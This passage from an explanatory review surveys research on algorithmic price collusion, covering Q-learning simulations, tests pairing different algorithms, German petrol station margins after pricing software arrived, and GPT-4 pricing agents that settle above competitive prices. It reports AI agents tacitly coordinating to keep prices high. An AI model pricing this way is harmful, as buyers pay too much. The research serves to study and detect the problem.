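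To find out what was keeping prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Both programs then went back to following what they had learned. On average, the rival cut its own price in the next round, and the two prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The seller that cut first usually earned 3 to 4 percent less discounted profit than if it had left its price alone, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

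The programs learned this response without anyone coding it, and it requires no planning. In the rows of the table where one seller has just undercut the other, low prices happen to have the highest estimates. A price cut leads to one of those rows, so the estimate for cutting includes the several rounds of low profits that follow. From the rows where both prices are low, the programs raise their prices again. In 92 percent of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible starting points.

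After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next round before raising them again. This pattern is hard to explain as prices drifting back to a stable level.

Calvano and colleagues also tested cases in which threats can't work. When they removed the programs' memory, so that the programs couldn't respond to a price cut, Δ fell to slightly more than the grid alone could explain. They also lowered δ, because a seller that cares little about the future has no reason to fear a response. At a δ of 0.35, just below the level at which even a grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price, Δ fell to 0.16. It rose a little at still lower values of δ, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the change in δ also disrupted the learning.

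### More sellers and less tidy markets

Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Some of the decline may be due to poorer learning, because the table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to around 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues let three programs experiment for longer, Δ rose to about 0.75. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, but in some later experiments people colluded about as much as the programs.

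Prices also stayed high in other versions of the market. When one seller's cost was half the other's, Δ was 0.76. When demand varied randomly and the programs couldn't predict it, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the size of the changes. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, Δ was still 0.70.

Random entry and exit by another seller weakened coordination the most. Δ fell below 0.60, the programs responded only mildly to price cuts, and many of the cuts were profitable. Punishment does not easily explain this result, since the sellers kept a nontrivial part of the monopoly profit even though punishment often failed to deter price cuts.

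### When sellers take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at exactly the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, so each price stayed fixed while the rival responded. The products were identical, and the cheaper seller got all the buyers. Each program chose among seven prices from 0 to 1, based only on the rival's current price. The monopoly price was 0.5.

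In 667 of 1,000 runs, profits after 500,000 rounds were above Klein's competitive benchmark and neither program could do better against the other's strategy. In 241 of those, both sellers charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in these 241 runs, prices spiraled downward, leaving that seller worse off, and then returned to the monopoly price. The price jumped straight back in each run, but the average rose gradually because the runs recovered at different times.

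The result changed when Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven. The programs undercut each other in small steps until one jumped to a much higher price and the descent began again. Economists call this pattern, which also occurs at petrol stations, an Edgeworth cycle. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but almost no run ended in an equilibrium. The same program made the costly jump every time, while its rival waited and then undercut it. The jumping program could have earned more with a different strategy but had not learned it, so the high average price was at least partly the result of a mistake.

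### Learned threats or incomplete learning?

According to *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026), Calvano and colleagues later distinguished genuine collusion, in which a learned threat keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have merely failed to discover that cutting prices would be profitable.

Buyers pay too much whether a seller's algorithm sets a high price by mistake or as its best reply to its rivals. The distinction matters because a seller has a reason to fix a mistake but gains nothing by abandoning a best reply. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop a program that made gross errors. But a seller stuck at the monopoly price by mistake earns about 50 percent more than it would under competition, so its owner may not notice anything wrong.

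The suspicion that these prices are spurious predates the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found high prices among Q-learning programs that chose quantities instead of prices. Prices were even higher among programs with no memory or no concern for the future, which cannot sustain collusion with threats. Abada and Lambin simulated traders buying and selling stored energy, and attributed seemingly collusive prices to programs that had not experimented enough. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada, in later work with other colleagues, found no collusion among Q-learning programs that kept experimenting at a high enough rate.

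An ordinary Q-learning program corrects only the estimate for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also tested programs that work out after each round what every other price would have earned and correct those estimates too. According to den Boer and colleagues, this brought prices down to the competitive level. A program that calculates the profit from undercutting doesn't have to find it by trial and error. But the calculation requires the seller to know how many buyers it would have attracted at each price, and Bichler and colleagues point out that sellers on large online platforms often know little about demand beyond their own sales. Ordinary Q-learning may therefore be more realistic.

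Banchio and Mantegazza also showed that programs which seldom experiment can start to change prices together because their estimation errors become correlated, as Chica and colleagues explain. Suppose two sellers have both been charging a low price for some time. Each program's estimate of the profit from the low price falls as meagre profits come in, while its estimate for the high price stays the same because neither seller is charging it. Eventually both programs return to the high price at about the same time and earn well from it, until one undercuts the other and the sequence starts again.

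Hansen, Misra and Pai found that sellers can also reach high prices with UCB, a method that picks whichever price has the highest plausible payoff given the results so far. When demand is not too noisy, two identical copies test much the same prices in the same rounds, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. Bichler and colleagues got high prices from UCB too, but the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. Three other common methods they tested settled at the competitive price.

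The most detailed criticism of Calvano and colleagues' conclusion comes from den Boer and colleagues. With only two prices and one round of memory, there are just 16 possible strategies, so they could check every pair. Three strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use them:

- always charge the low price;
- grim trigger;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round and the low price if they didn't.

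Only win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger sustain the high price by responding to a price cut. In 1,000 runs, 41 percent ended with both sellers on win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4 percent with both on grim trigger. Another 3.6 percent ended at the low price, and the remaining 53 percent did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a good deal of the high pricing occurred without an effective threat against price cuts.

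Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that forcing a price cut is a good test for punishment. They describe two strategies under which both sellers start at the high price and seller 1 is forced to cut. Seller 2 then cuts too, seller 1 stays low for a round, and both return to the high price, with seller 1 worse off. This looks just like punishment, but seller 1 never reacts to a cut by seller 2, so seller 2 could undercut it in every round without being punished. The example shows that one price path is weak evidence about a whole strategy, though a test that forced each seller in turn to cut would reveal that seller 1 doesn't react.

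Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy and compared it with what the rival had learned. In about half of the sessions, the programs had reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither could have improved on its prices. The average loss across all sessions was only 0.2 percent. Profits in the equilibrium sessions were as high as in the rest, with Δ again about 0.85, and incomplete learning does not explain them. A seller in those sessions couldn't gain by undercutting a price far above the competitive level, and the rival's response must be the reason.

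It may well explain some of the others. Den Boer and colleagues accept that genuine collusion may be common with 15 prices and say only that the forced cuts do not prove it. The simulations seem to produce both collusive and non-collusive high prices, in proportions that depend on how many prices the programs can choose from, how long they experiment and which estimates they correct.

### High prices without threats

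Chica and colleagues prove that spurious high prices are not just a quirk of particular settings, which can't be established by simulation alone. Their proof covers any number of Q-learning sellers and any finite list of prices. In their model, the programs experiment for a limited time, during which they are more likely to choose prices with higher estimates, and afterwards always choose the price with the highest estimate. If the estimates for a high price are good enough compared with those for the alternatives when experimenting stops, charging that price keeps confirming its estimate, and the sellers never leave it.

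Chica and colleagues then show that the programs can reach such a table on their own, even if every estimate starts at zero. Suppose that, by chance, both sellers charge the same high price in every round of the experimental phase. Each profit raises the estimate for that price, while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero because neither program has tried them. When the experiments end, both programs keep the high price, although neither has punished the other or learned that undercutting would be more profitable.

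The same luck could also lock in the competitive price. The proof shows that sellers have some chance of settling on the high price, but it relies on a single, very unlikely sequence of events. With two sellers and 15 prices, the chance that both pick a particular price in the first round is 1 in 225. The theorem therefore shows that sellers can get stuck at high prices without threats, but not how often they do.

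A single seller can make this sort of mistake too. In 1974 Rothschild showed that a shop that learns about its customers by trying out prices may settle permanently on the wrong one, even if it experiments optimally. The shop revises its opinion of a price only when it charges that price, so after enough bad luck with the right price, it stops charging it.

Chica and colleagues describe a failure to learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high with neither threats nor mistakes. In its model, one seller commits to a learning program with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that in the long run it earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against this program. It may simply draw its price at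 random from a fixed distribution, in which case it can't threaten the first seller because its prices don't depend on what the first seller charges.

A small example shows why prices stay high. Buyers will pay at most 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller makes the sale, so competition should push the price close to zero. Suppose the second seller draws a new price between 0.37 and 1 each round, and the probability that it exceeds any level p in that range below 1 is 0.37/p. If the first seller charges p, it wins the sale with that probability and earns p × 0.37/p, or 0.37 on average, whatever p is. Charging 0.50 wins about three rounds in four, but earns no more on average than charging almost 1 and winning about one in three. By changing the probabilities slightly, the second seller can make prices just below 1 the most profitable for the first seller, whose learning program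 will find them. The second seller then has the lower price in 63 percent of rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers pay an average of 0.74, which matches the minimum share of the monopoly price suggested by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical results.

If the first seller's program meets a stricter version of the no-regret condition, the second seller can choose a distribution of prices that leaves neither seller with a reason to switch. This result contradicts the common view among economists, which Calvano and colleagues share, that prices above the competitive level must come from a threat or a failure to optimise.

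The result requires one seller to commit to a program that adapts and the other to exploit that adaptation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in this market converge to the competitive level when both sellers use certain common no-regret methods.

### How long learning takes

For the middle values of α and β, the strategies of Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That is about eight years if prices change every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they change once a day. Profits start to rise long before then. Still, no shop would let a program set prices largely at random for months in the hope that its competitor was doing the same.

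The two-price market shows why learning takes so long. Early on, a program's rival sets prices mostly at random, so the rival's prices don't reward or punish anything the program does. With δ = 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only when random prices make up less than about 52 percent of choices, and win-stay, lose-shift only when they make up less than 29 percent. Even then, both programs must happen to try the high price in the same round several times, at short enough intervals that neither learns to avoid it first. In den Boer and colleagues' main simulation, the chance that both would try it by random experiment in a given round was about 2 percent when win-stay, lose-shift first became an equilibrium, and below 0.01 percent by round 40,000.

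Ending the experiments sooner doesn't solve the problem, as another set of runs by den Boer and colleagues shows.

| How fast experiments fade (β) | Round when win-stay, lose-shift becomes viable | Runs ending in a threat-based equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

Den Boer and colleagues also calculate that for a seller with δ = 0.95, everything earned after round 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to discounted profit, so high prices learned later barely benefit it. During the first 165 rounds, the programs in Calvano and colleagues' market set prices almost entirely at random. Because 13 of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price, random pricing alone gives a Δ of about 0.50. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing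 would earn the sellers less than competition does.

This objection is partly about the choice of δ. If a round lasts five minutes, δ = 0.95 describes a seller that hardly cares about tomorrow. A seller that changes its price daily and faces an interest rate of 3.7 percent a year has a δ of about 0.9999. But Q-learning works badly when δ is very close to 1, because the values to be estimated become so large that the programs stop experimenting before their estimates reach them. In the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in a threat-based equilibrium fell towards zero, and Klein's programs failed in the same way.

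The *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* also argues that the two sellers must start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices, and concludes that they would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to do so. This seems too strong as a general claim, because Calvano and colleagues still found high prices when they gave the programs different learning settings. But it is a fair criticism of the baseline experiment, in which even the starting estimates depend on knowledge of demand that a new program wouldn't have.

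### Training before deployment

A firm could avoid the long wait by training its program in a simulated market first. Developers of game-playing programs do this routinely, but a pricing program also has to coordinate with its opponent, and an opponent it didn't train with may have learned a different way to coordinate.

Calvano and colleagues tested this by separating programs that had learned together and pairing each with one it had not trained against. Δ fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, not far above what the price grid alone could produce. The new pairs then kept updating their tables, without random experiments, and Δ rose again. It settled somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the first training took. The first training therefore made later learning faster, but most of what each program had learned was specific to the program it had trained with.

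Even a tenth of the original time is tens of thousands of rounds. Den Boer and colleagues also object that a simulation can't show a firm how its real customers respond to prices. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that collusion broke down when they moved trained programs from the training environment to a different market.

The outcome is different if both sellers use copies of the same trained program. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) trained a Q-learning program against other programs and then froze it, because learning during use would have been too slow. The market had two sellers, six possible prices from 0 to 5, and buyers who would pay up to 4. The program learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. Two copies that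 start from any other pair of prices will both charge 1 in the next round and the monopoly price of 4 in the round after that, without learning anything about each other.

Normann and colleagues tested this program in a laboratory with 300 participants, whom they assigned to three groups. One group set prices by hand, another could hand over all pricing to the program at the start of each game, and the third could ask it for recommendations and override them. Participants knew that the program could raise their profits, and between 45 and 86 percent adopted it, depending on the group and the game. In the first of five games, prices were highest in the group that could delegate fully. By the last game, both groups with access to the program had lower prices than the group without it, because participants had repeatedly overridden its recommendations or undercut sellers that followed it.

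## Does the effect survive when sellers use different algorithms?

In most of the simulations that produced high prices, both sellers used the same learning method with the same settings. Two shops that set up their pricing software separately will rarely end up with the same program. The simulations show that separate programs can reach high prices without communicating, but they are much weaker evidence about programs designed by different people.

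Matching settings could make coordination easier. Two Q-learning programs on the same schedule stop experimenting at the same time, so each faces a steady rival just as it settles on a strategy. Two copies of UCB, the method that Hansen, Misra and Pai studied, test similar prices in the same rounds. If high prices depend on this shared timing, they should be rarer when the programs differ.

### Choosing the same algorithm

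Suppose two shops can each install program X or program Y. Prices end up high if both install X, but at the competitive level under any other combination. Each shop therefore gains from installing X only if the other does too, so they need to coordinate on a program instead of a price.

If the sellers settle on X by talking to each other, they have made an agreement about pricing, as the poster sellers on Amazon did, and the law can apply to it. They might also arrive at X without talking, because both buy the most popular product or copy their settings from the same tutorial. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that the real danger may arise when sellers choose their programs and settings, before the programs start competing. Pricing specialists at rival firms may know each other's work well, and an industry may come to share a view of how best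 to set up a pricing program.

Experiments in which sellers use different pricing programs matter for the law as well as for economics. If a program also earns the most against other programs, there is nothing suspicious about two shops both choosing it. If it does badly against everything except a copy of itself, a shop has little reason to install it unless it expects its rival to do the same.

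### Partners from other training runs

Calvano and colleagues tested the smallest possible mismatch by pairing programs that used the same learning method and settings but had learned with different partners. The programs lost most of their extra profit, though further learning restored most of it.

Eschenbaum and colleagues ran a similar test with learning switched off, so the results show how the programs price in a new market using only what they had already learned. They used the same two-seller market with 20 possible prices and eight levels of production cost. They raised product quality along with cost, so the sellers could earn the same profits at every cost level, but at different prices. In training, the average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.87. At the highest cost, most of the available prices were below the competitive price, so pricing at random would have earned less than competing.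 Δ was still 0.73, which suggests that the high profits did not come from a price list that favored high prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then paired each program with one from a training run that differed only in its random numbers. Profits fell to about the competitive level on average and stayed there however long the frozen programs played. If the new rival also had a different production cost, Δ was on average 72 percent lower than in training, and the seller with the lower cost got most of what remained. Profits recovered when the programs could learn again, but the researchers thought this would take too long in a real market.

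The programs failed with new partners because two pairs can charge the same high price and still respond differently to every other combination of prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared two such pairs. One pair returned to the high price from any starting point, and the other only from some. They then matched one program from each pair and traced the possible outcomes. There were several, and none was the price that both programs had charged with their old partners.

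Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a larger scale, with programs from 1,024 training runs and 2,000 random pairings. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Programs that had charged exactly the same price with their old partners did no better, with an index of 0.14.

They also had each program play against nine fixed, hand-written strategies, which is closer to meeting a competitor with different software. Even against a seller that always charged the monopoly price, the programs' own price index averaged only 0.22. Against a grim trigger seller, which started at a high price and would have stayed there if not undercut, 77 percent of the programs cut their price within four rounds and set off a permanent price war. The programs had not learned a general rule that high prices are worth protecting. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller in a trained pair to raise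 its price, the other usually cut its own, much as it did after a price cut.

Even the original pairs were vulnerable to a better program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each program's strategy fixed and calculated its partner's best possible reply. On average, that reply would have earned the partner 17.5 percent more than the strategy it had learned. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs had learned the best reply to their partner. A competitor with different software might find the best reply more often, especially if its software could work out the rival's strategy.

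Eschenbaum and colleagues did find one way to make high prices carry over to new partners, which was to let each program see only its own last price and not its rival's. In the markets with higher costs, the programs still learned to earn high profits, and earned almost as much with partners they had never met. A program with so little information can learn only simple patterns, which are less specific to one partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competing firms could achieve lasting collusion by settling on the same broad design and then training their programs separately.

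However, those high prices may not last against a rival with a different design. A program without access to its rival's price cannot respond directly to a price cut. The programs also earned less when they kept learning than when they stayed frozen, which suggests that further learning tended to lower prices. So this result illustrates the idea that collusion needs similar programs more than it contradicts it.

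### When sellers choose which program to use

Random pairing ignores the fact that real sellers would choose software that works well against unfamiliar competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* includes this choice. The researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and sorted the programs by how much they earned with their training partners and how well they performed against a rival that exploited them as fully as possible. Each seller then chose a type of program and how quickly it would keep learning, from ten options that included an untrained program.

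The researchers ran the ten options against each other for 10,000 rounds, or a little over three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They then looked for equilibria among the options.

When both sellers had a production cost of 1, collusion survived. In one equilibrium, both sellers chose programs that had colluded in training and that relearned quickly, and Δ was about 0.70. In another, they chose at random among several collusive programs, and Δ was about 0.50. The results held when the researchers offered a finer choice of learning rates, so the sellers did not need to pick exactly the same rate. This is the best evidence that Q-learning programs can reach high prices against programs they did not train with in a realistic amount of time. It also weakens den Boer and colleagues' argument that the sellers would have to agree on their settings in advance.

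The result depended heavily on costs. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, high prices did not last. The lower-cost seller had more to gain from undercutting, so it nearly always chose a program that had colluded little in training and hardly changed afterwards. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of 0.76 with an even larger difference in costs, but they assigned both sellers the same algorithm, whereas a seller that can choose may prefer a program that competes. Collusion also declined when both sellers had a cost of 0.8, and it was weaker when the sellers had less time or when their programs started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn.

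The experiment also included some choices between learning methods. Sellers that could choose only among UCB programs colluded more than sellers that could choose only among Q-learning programs. But an untrained Q-learning program was a best reply to most of the UCB options. A seller that expected its rival to use UCB would therefore often have had reason to use Q-learning instead, so the high prices between two UCB sellers might not have lasted.

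These equilibria still make collusion easier to find in one respect, because they assume that each seller knows its rival's cost and can work out how much every option would earn. An equilibrium also shows only that neither seller would want to switch. It doesn't explain how two sellers that can't talk would both come to choose collusive programs.

### Different learning methods in the same market

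*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by putting entirely different methods in the same market. Before turning to language models, the researchers tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairs, including each algorithm against a copy of itself, and ran each pair ten times for 10 million rounds. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller got every customer. Their price index is 0 when the price equals the cost of production and 1 at the highest price allowed, so it isn't directly comparable with Δ.

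Two copies of UCB ended with an index of 0.93, close to the ceiling. UCB scores each price by the average profit it has earned, plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest score. Against five of the other six algorithms, UCB ended in the competitive range, probably because the other algorithm experiments at different times than UCB does. It sometimes charges a low price while UCB is charging a high one, and takes all the customers, so the average profit from UCB's high price falls.

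Most of the algorithms in the round robin competed whichever algorithm they faced. Six of the seven became competitive against copies of themselves, and 19 of the 21 mixed pairs also became competitive. The results as a whole therefore do not show that variety protects buyers. The two mixed pairs that did not become competitive were UCB with PPO, at 0.25, and PPO with weighted fictitious play, at 0.46. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that gradually shifts towards choices that have earned more. Weighted fictitious play predicts the rival's price from its recent prices and charges whatever would earn the most against that prediction. PPO and weighted fictitious play each became competitive against copies of themselves, so prices were higher when they faced each other than when either faced its own copy.

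Earlier experiments by Bichler and colleagues showed more clearly that prices were lower when sellers used different algorithms. Prices stayed high only when both sellers used UCB, and even then the results varied widely between runs. The same was true with logit demand and when the sellers had different costs. Nearly all mixed pairs ended close to the competitive price, though UCB's price was slightly above it when the other seller used a method that sometimes picks a price at random.

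The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect competition between many different programs. Its main proof covers "mean-based" algorithms, which hardly ever charge a price that would have earned clearly less on average than some other price. If all sellers have the same costs and use algorithms of this kind, their prices eventually settle at or near the competitive level, even if the algorithms differ and the sellers start at different times. The proof doesn't cover UCB, and it doesn't establish how long prices take to settle.

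They might have to wait a long time, because pairs in the round robin that learned only by trial and error took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle in the competitive range, or almost six years if prices change every five minutes. Den Boer and colleagues had objected that Q-learning programs take too long to learn to collude, but some programs also take a long time to learn to compete. Pairs that could calculate what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds.

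The round robin is good evidence about common learning methods, but its seven algorithms did not include Q-learning with a memory of the last round's prices, the algorithm used in the best-known simulations of collusion. It therefore does not show what would happen if such a Q-learning program competed against one of the seven.

### Margins at German petrol stations

Real sellers can use different software, and the best-known study of them concerns petrol stations in Germany. Since 2013, stations there have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers. A station's software can therefore track competitors' prices without confidential data. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined how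 this software affected margins, the difference between pump and wholesale prices.

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones had. Two of them describe the method in a shorter article, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each aspect, they found the week with the clearest break. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

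About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming available. That timing is consistent with adoption, but the count depends on the test. A working version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*) used three measures instead of four and classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters. Either test could misclassify a station with a new, more active manager as an adopter.

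Stations that adopted might also have been different from the start. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may help pay for new technology, and that its decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. The estimate would be wrong if headquarters changed something else that affected margins at the same time, such as the brand's general pricing policy.

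Comparing local markets is more informative. Assad and colleagues found that margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, and that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing algorithms. In the working version, Assad and colleagues found no change in average margins or prices when only one of two stations adopted. Clark and Ershov report that margins were almost 40 percent higher in markets where all stations adopted than in markets where none did. MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gives 30 percent.

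If the software had only helped stations forecast demand or track wholesale prices, stations without competitors and the only adopter in a town with two stations should also have benefited. The pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The working version also found that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut each other, since the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also needed a long time. But the simulated programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, while a station that changes its price ten times a day sets fewer than 4,000 prices in a year. If the stations' software learned to keep prices high, it must have learned much more efficiently. That is possible because,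 according to Clark and Ershov, such software starts by training on past prices, sales and costs. The data also end in December 2018, so for two stations that adopted in the summer of 2017, they include only about six months of higher margins.

The stations' behavior is consistent with tacit collusion but doesn't prove it. After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A competitive station would also match price cuts. In the working version, however, the more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Faster matching, less undercutting and higher margins together are harder to explain as ordinary competition.

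### Did the stations share a vendor?

It is unclear whether the petrol study shows that separate algorithms can learn to collude, though it is often cited as evidence of this. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not observe whether competing stations used the same software. They add that a vendor that collected data from all its clients and supplied it to each of them could act as the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

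Some competing stations probably used the same vendor, since Harrington (2024) says that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. He uses the petrol study as an example of the effects of third-party pricing software. The stations' position would still differ from that of RealPage's landlords, because petrol prices in Germany are public and the vendor did not need confidential data to see a price cut. The vendor might have learned something from pooled sales figures, which are not public, but the study has no evidence on whether any vendor pooled them. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the software companies or the petrol brands.

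The pattern of margins in Germany does not show whether the stations coordinated through a shared vendor or through separate algorithms that learned to collude. Margins rose only when every local station had adopted pricing software. This resembles the pattern in Harrington's test for an unlawful agreement, which treats prices that rise with the share of firms using a vendor's software as a sign that the firms adopted it together. But the test applies only if the stations shared a vendor, and separately built programs that had learned to collude would also raise margins only when they faced each other.

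The delay counts slightly in favor of independent learning, because a vendor that wanted to maximise its clients' joint profit could have recommended higher prices as soon as both stations had signed up. But two copies of one vendor's program could also have taken a year to adapt to each other. That would be learning without an agreement, but it would resemble the simulations in which both sellers use the same algorithm and would not show that different algorithms can do the same.

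Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol pricing software. With a list of each station's vendor, researchers could compare towns where competing stations used the same vendor with towns where they used different ones. If margins rose as much in both groups, a shared vendor could not be the main cause of the increase. The study would then be much stronger evidence that separately built programs can learn to keep prices high.

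## What happens when rival sellers use the same language model?

In experiments with language models, unlike in the German petrol study, researchers know exactly what the sellers share, because they choose the model and write the instructions. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly. A seller can describe its business in a few paragraphs and ask the model what to charge, even if the model wasn't designed for pricing.

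### From a written message to a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built a pricing agent that several later experiments copy. In each round, the agent sends the model a message that contains:

- instructions in ordinary language, with long-run profit as the top priority;
- the cost of a unit, and a price above which no customer would buy;
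- the seller's own prices, sales and profits over the last 100 rounds, and the competitor's prices;
- two files of notes, called plans and insights, that the model wrote in the previous round;
- a request to explain its thinking, rewrite the notes and choose a price.

The notes are needed because the model has no memory between queries. Fish and colleagues tested how much the notes matter in a market with only one seller. OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the notes, but in only 6 without them.

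A Q-learning program updates its table after every round, but the language model stays the same, so anything the agent learns about its market has to be in the message.

### High prices within 300 rounds

Fish and colleagues put two of these agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had simulated, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price for a single seller. The agents could not communicate. Their instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, and did not reveal that the competitor was also a program.

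The researchers compared two prompts, or sets of instructions, that both told the agent to explore different strategies. The first, more cautious prompt added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability." The second, more aggressive prompt suggested risky experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." The researchers tested each prompt in 21 runs of 300 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds of each run.

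Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the aggressive prompt, they averaged 1.69, and average profits imply a collusion index of about 0.55. With the cautious prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

The aggressive prompt gave the model no new information about customers. Fish and colleagues asked agents with the cautious prompt 20 times whether pricing below a competitor usually increases sales, and the agents answered yes every time. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. A shop owner could easily write either prompt without thinking about collusion.

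Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and when the two sellers used different prompts. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 instead of 1.689, but the agents wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues suggest that any mention of the future, even to play it down, may make it more prominent in the model's reasoning.

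The prompt's wording also affected bids in auctions. Two agents competing for the same item often bid well below what it was worth to them when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments. They bid almost the full value when the prompt instead pointed out that higher bids win more often.

If prices change every five minutes, the GPT-4 agents' 300 rounds take 25 hours, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs take about eight years to learn. The objection that no firm would wait for its program to learn is therefore weak against an agent that starts with a trained model. Unlike the Q-learning programs, the GPT-4 agents reached high prices without first practicing against each other.

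### Did the experiments stop too soon?

The prompt gave about 4.50 as the most that any customer would pay, far above the monopoly price of 1.925. This may have pushed prices up. Agents that started high and lowered their prices slowly might still have been above the competitive price after 300 rounds, even without coordination.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents started within 5 cents of the competitive price. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 still produced tacit collusion, so a high starting price is not the whole explanation.

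The length of the runs remains a concern. Keystone, a consultancy, found that two agents using OpenAI's o3-mini reached the competitive price after 500 to 700 rounds. Agents using GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000 rounds. Keystone concluded that more advanced models, particularly those that reason better, are less likely to produce supracompetitive prices.

Newer models don't clearly follow that pattern. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the cautious prompt and a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, and average profits imply a collusion index of 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, the index would have been 0.89, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers or between runs. Prices were still high after two years of progress in the models, though perhaps less consistently. But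 these runs also stopped at 300 rounds, well before o3-mini's prices had settled in Keystone's test, so it's unclear how long the high prices would have lasted.

### Fear of a price war

The agents write down their plans, so researchers can look there for the reasons behind a price. Fish and colleagues split the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the cautious prompt.

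A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether the reasons an agent wrote down affected its price. They returned each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and asked it for a price again. In 3,024 such trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both tests, so erasing them cannot alone explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

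This is good evidence that concern about price wars raises prices, but a single sentence had only a modest effect, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect was 0.058 with the aggressive prompt and 0.020 with the cautious one. Agents with the cautious prompt may already have been pricing as if they wanted to avoid a war, even when they didn't write about one.

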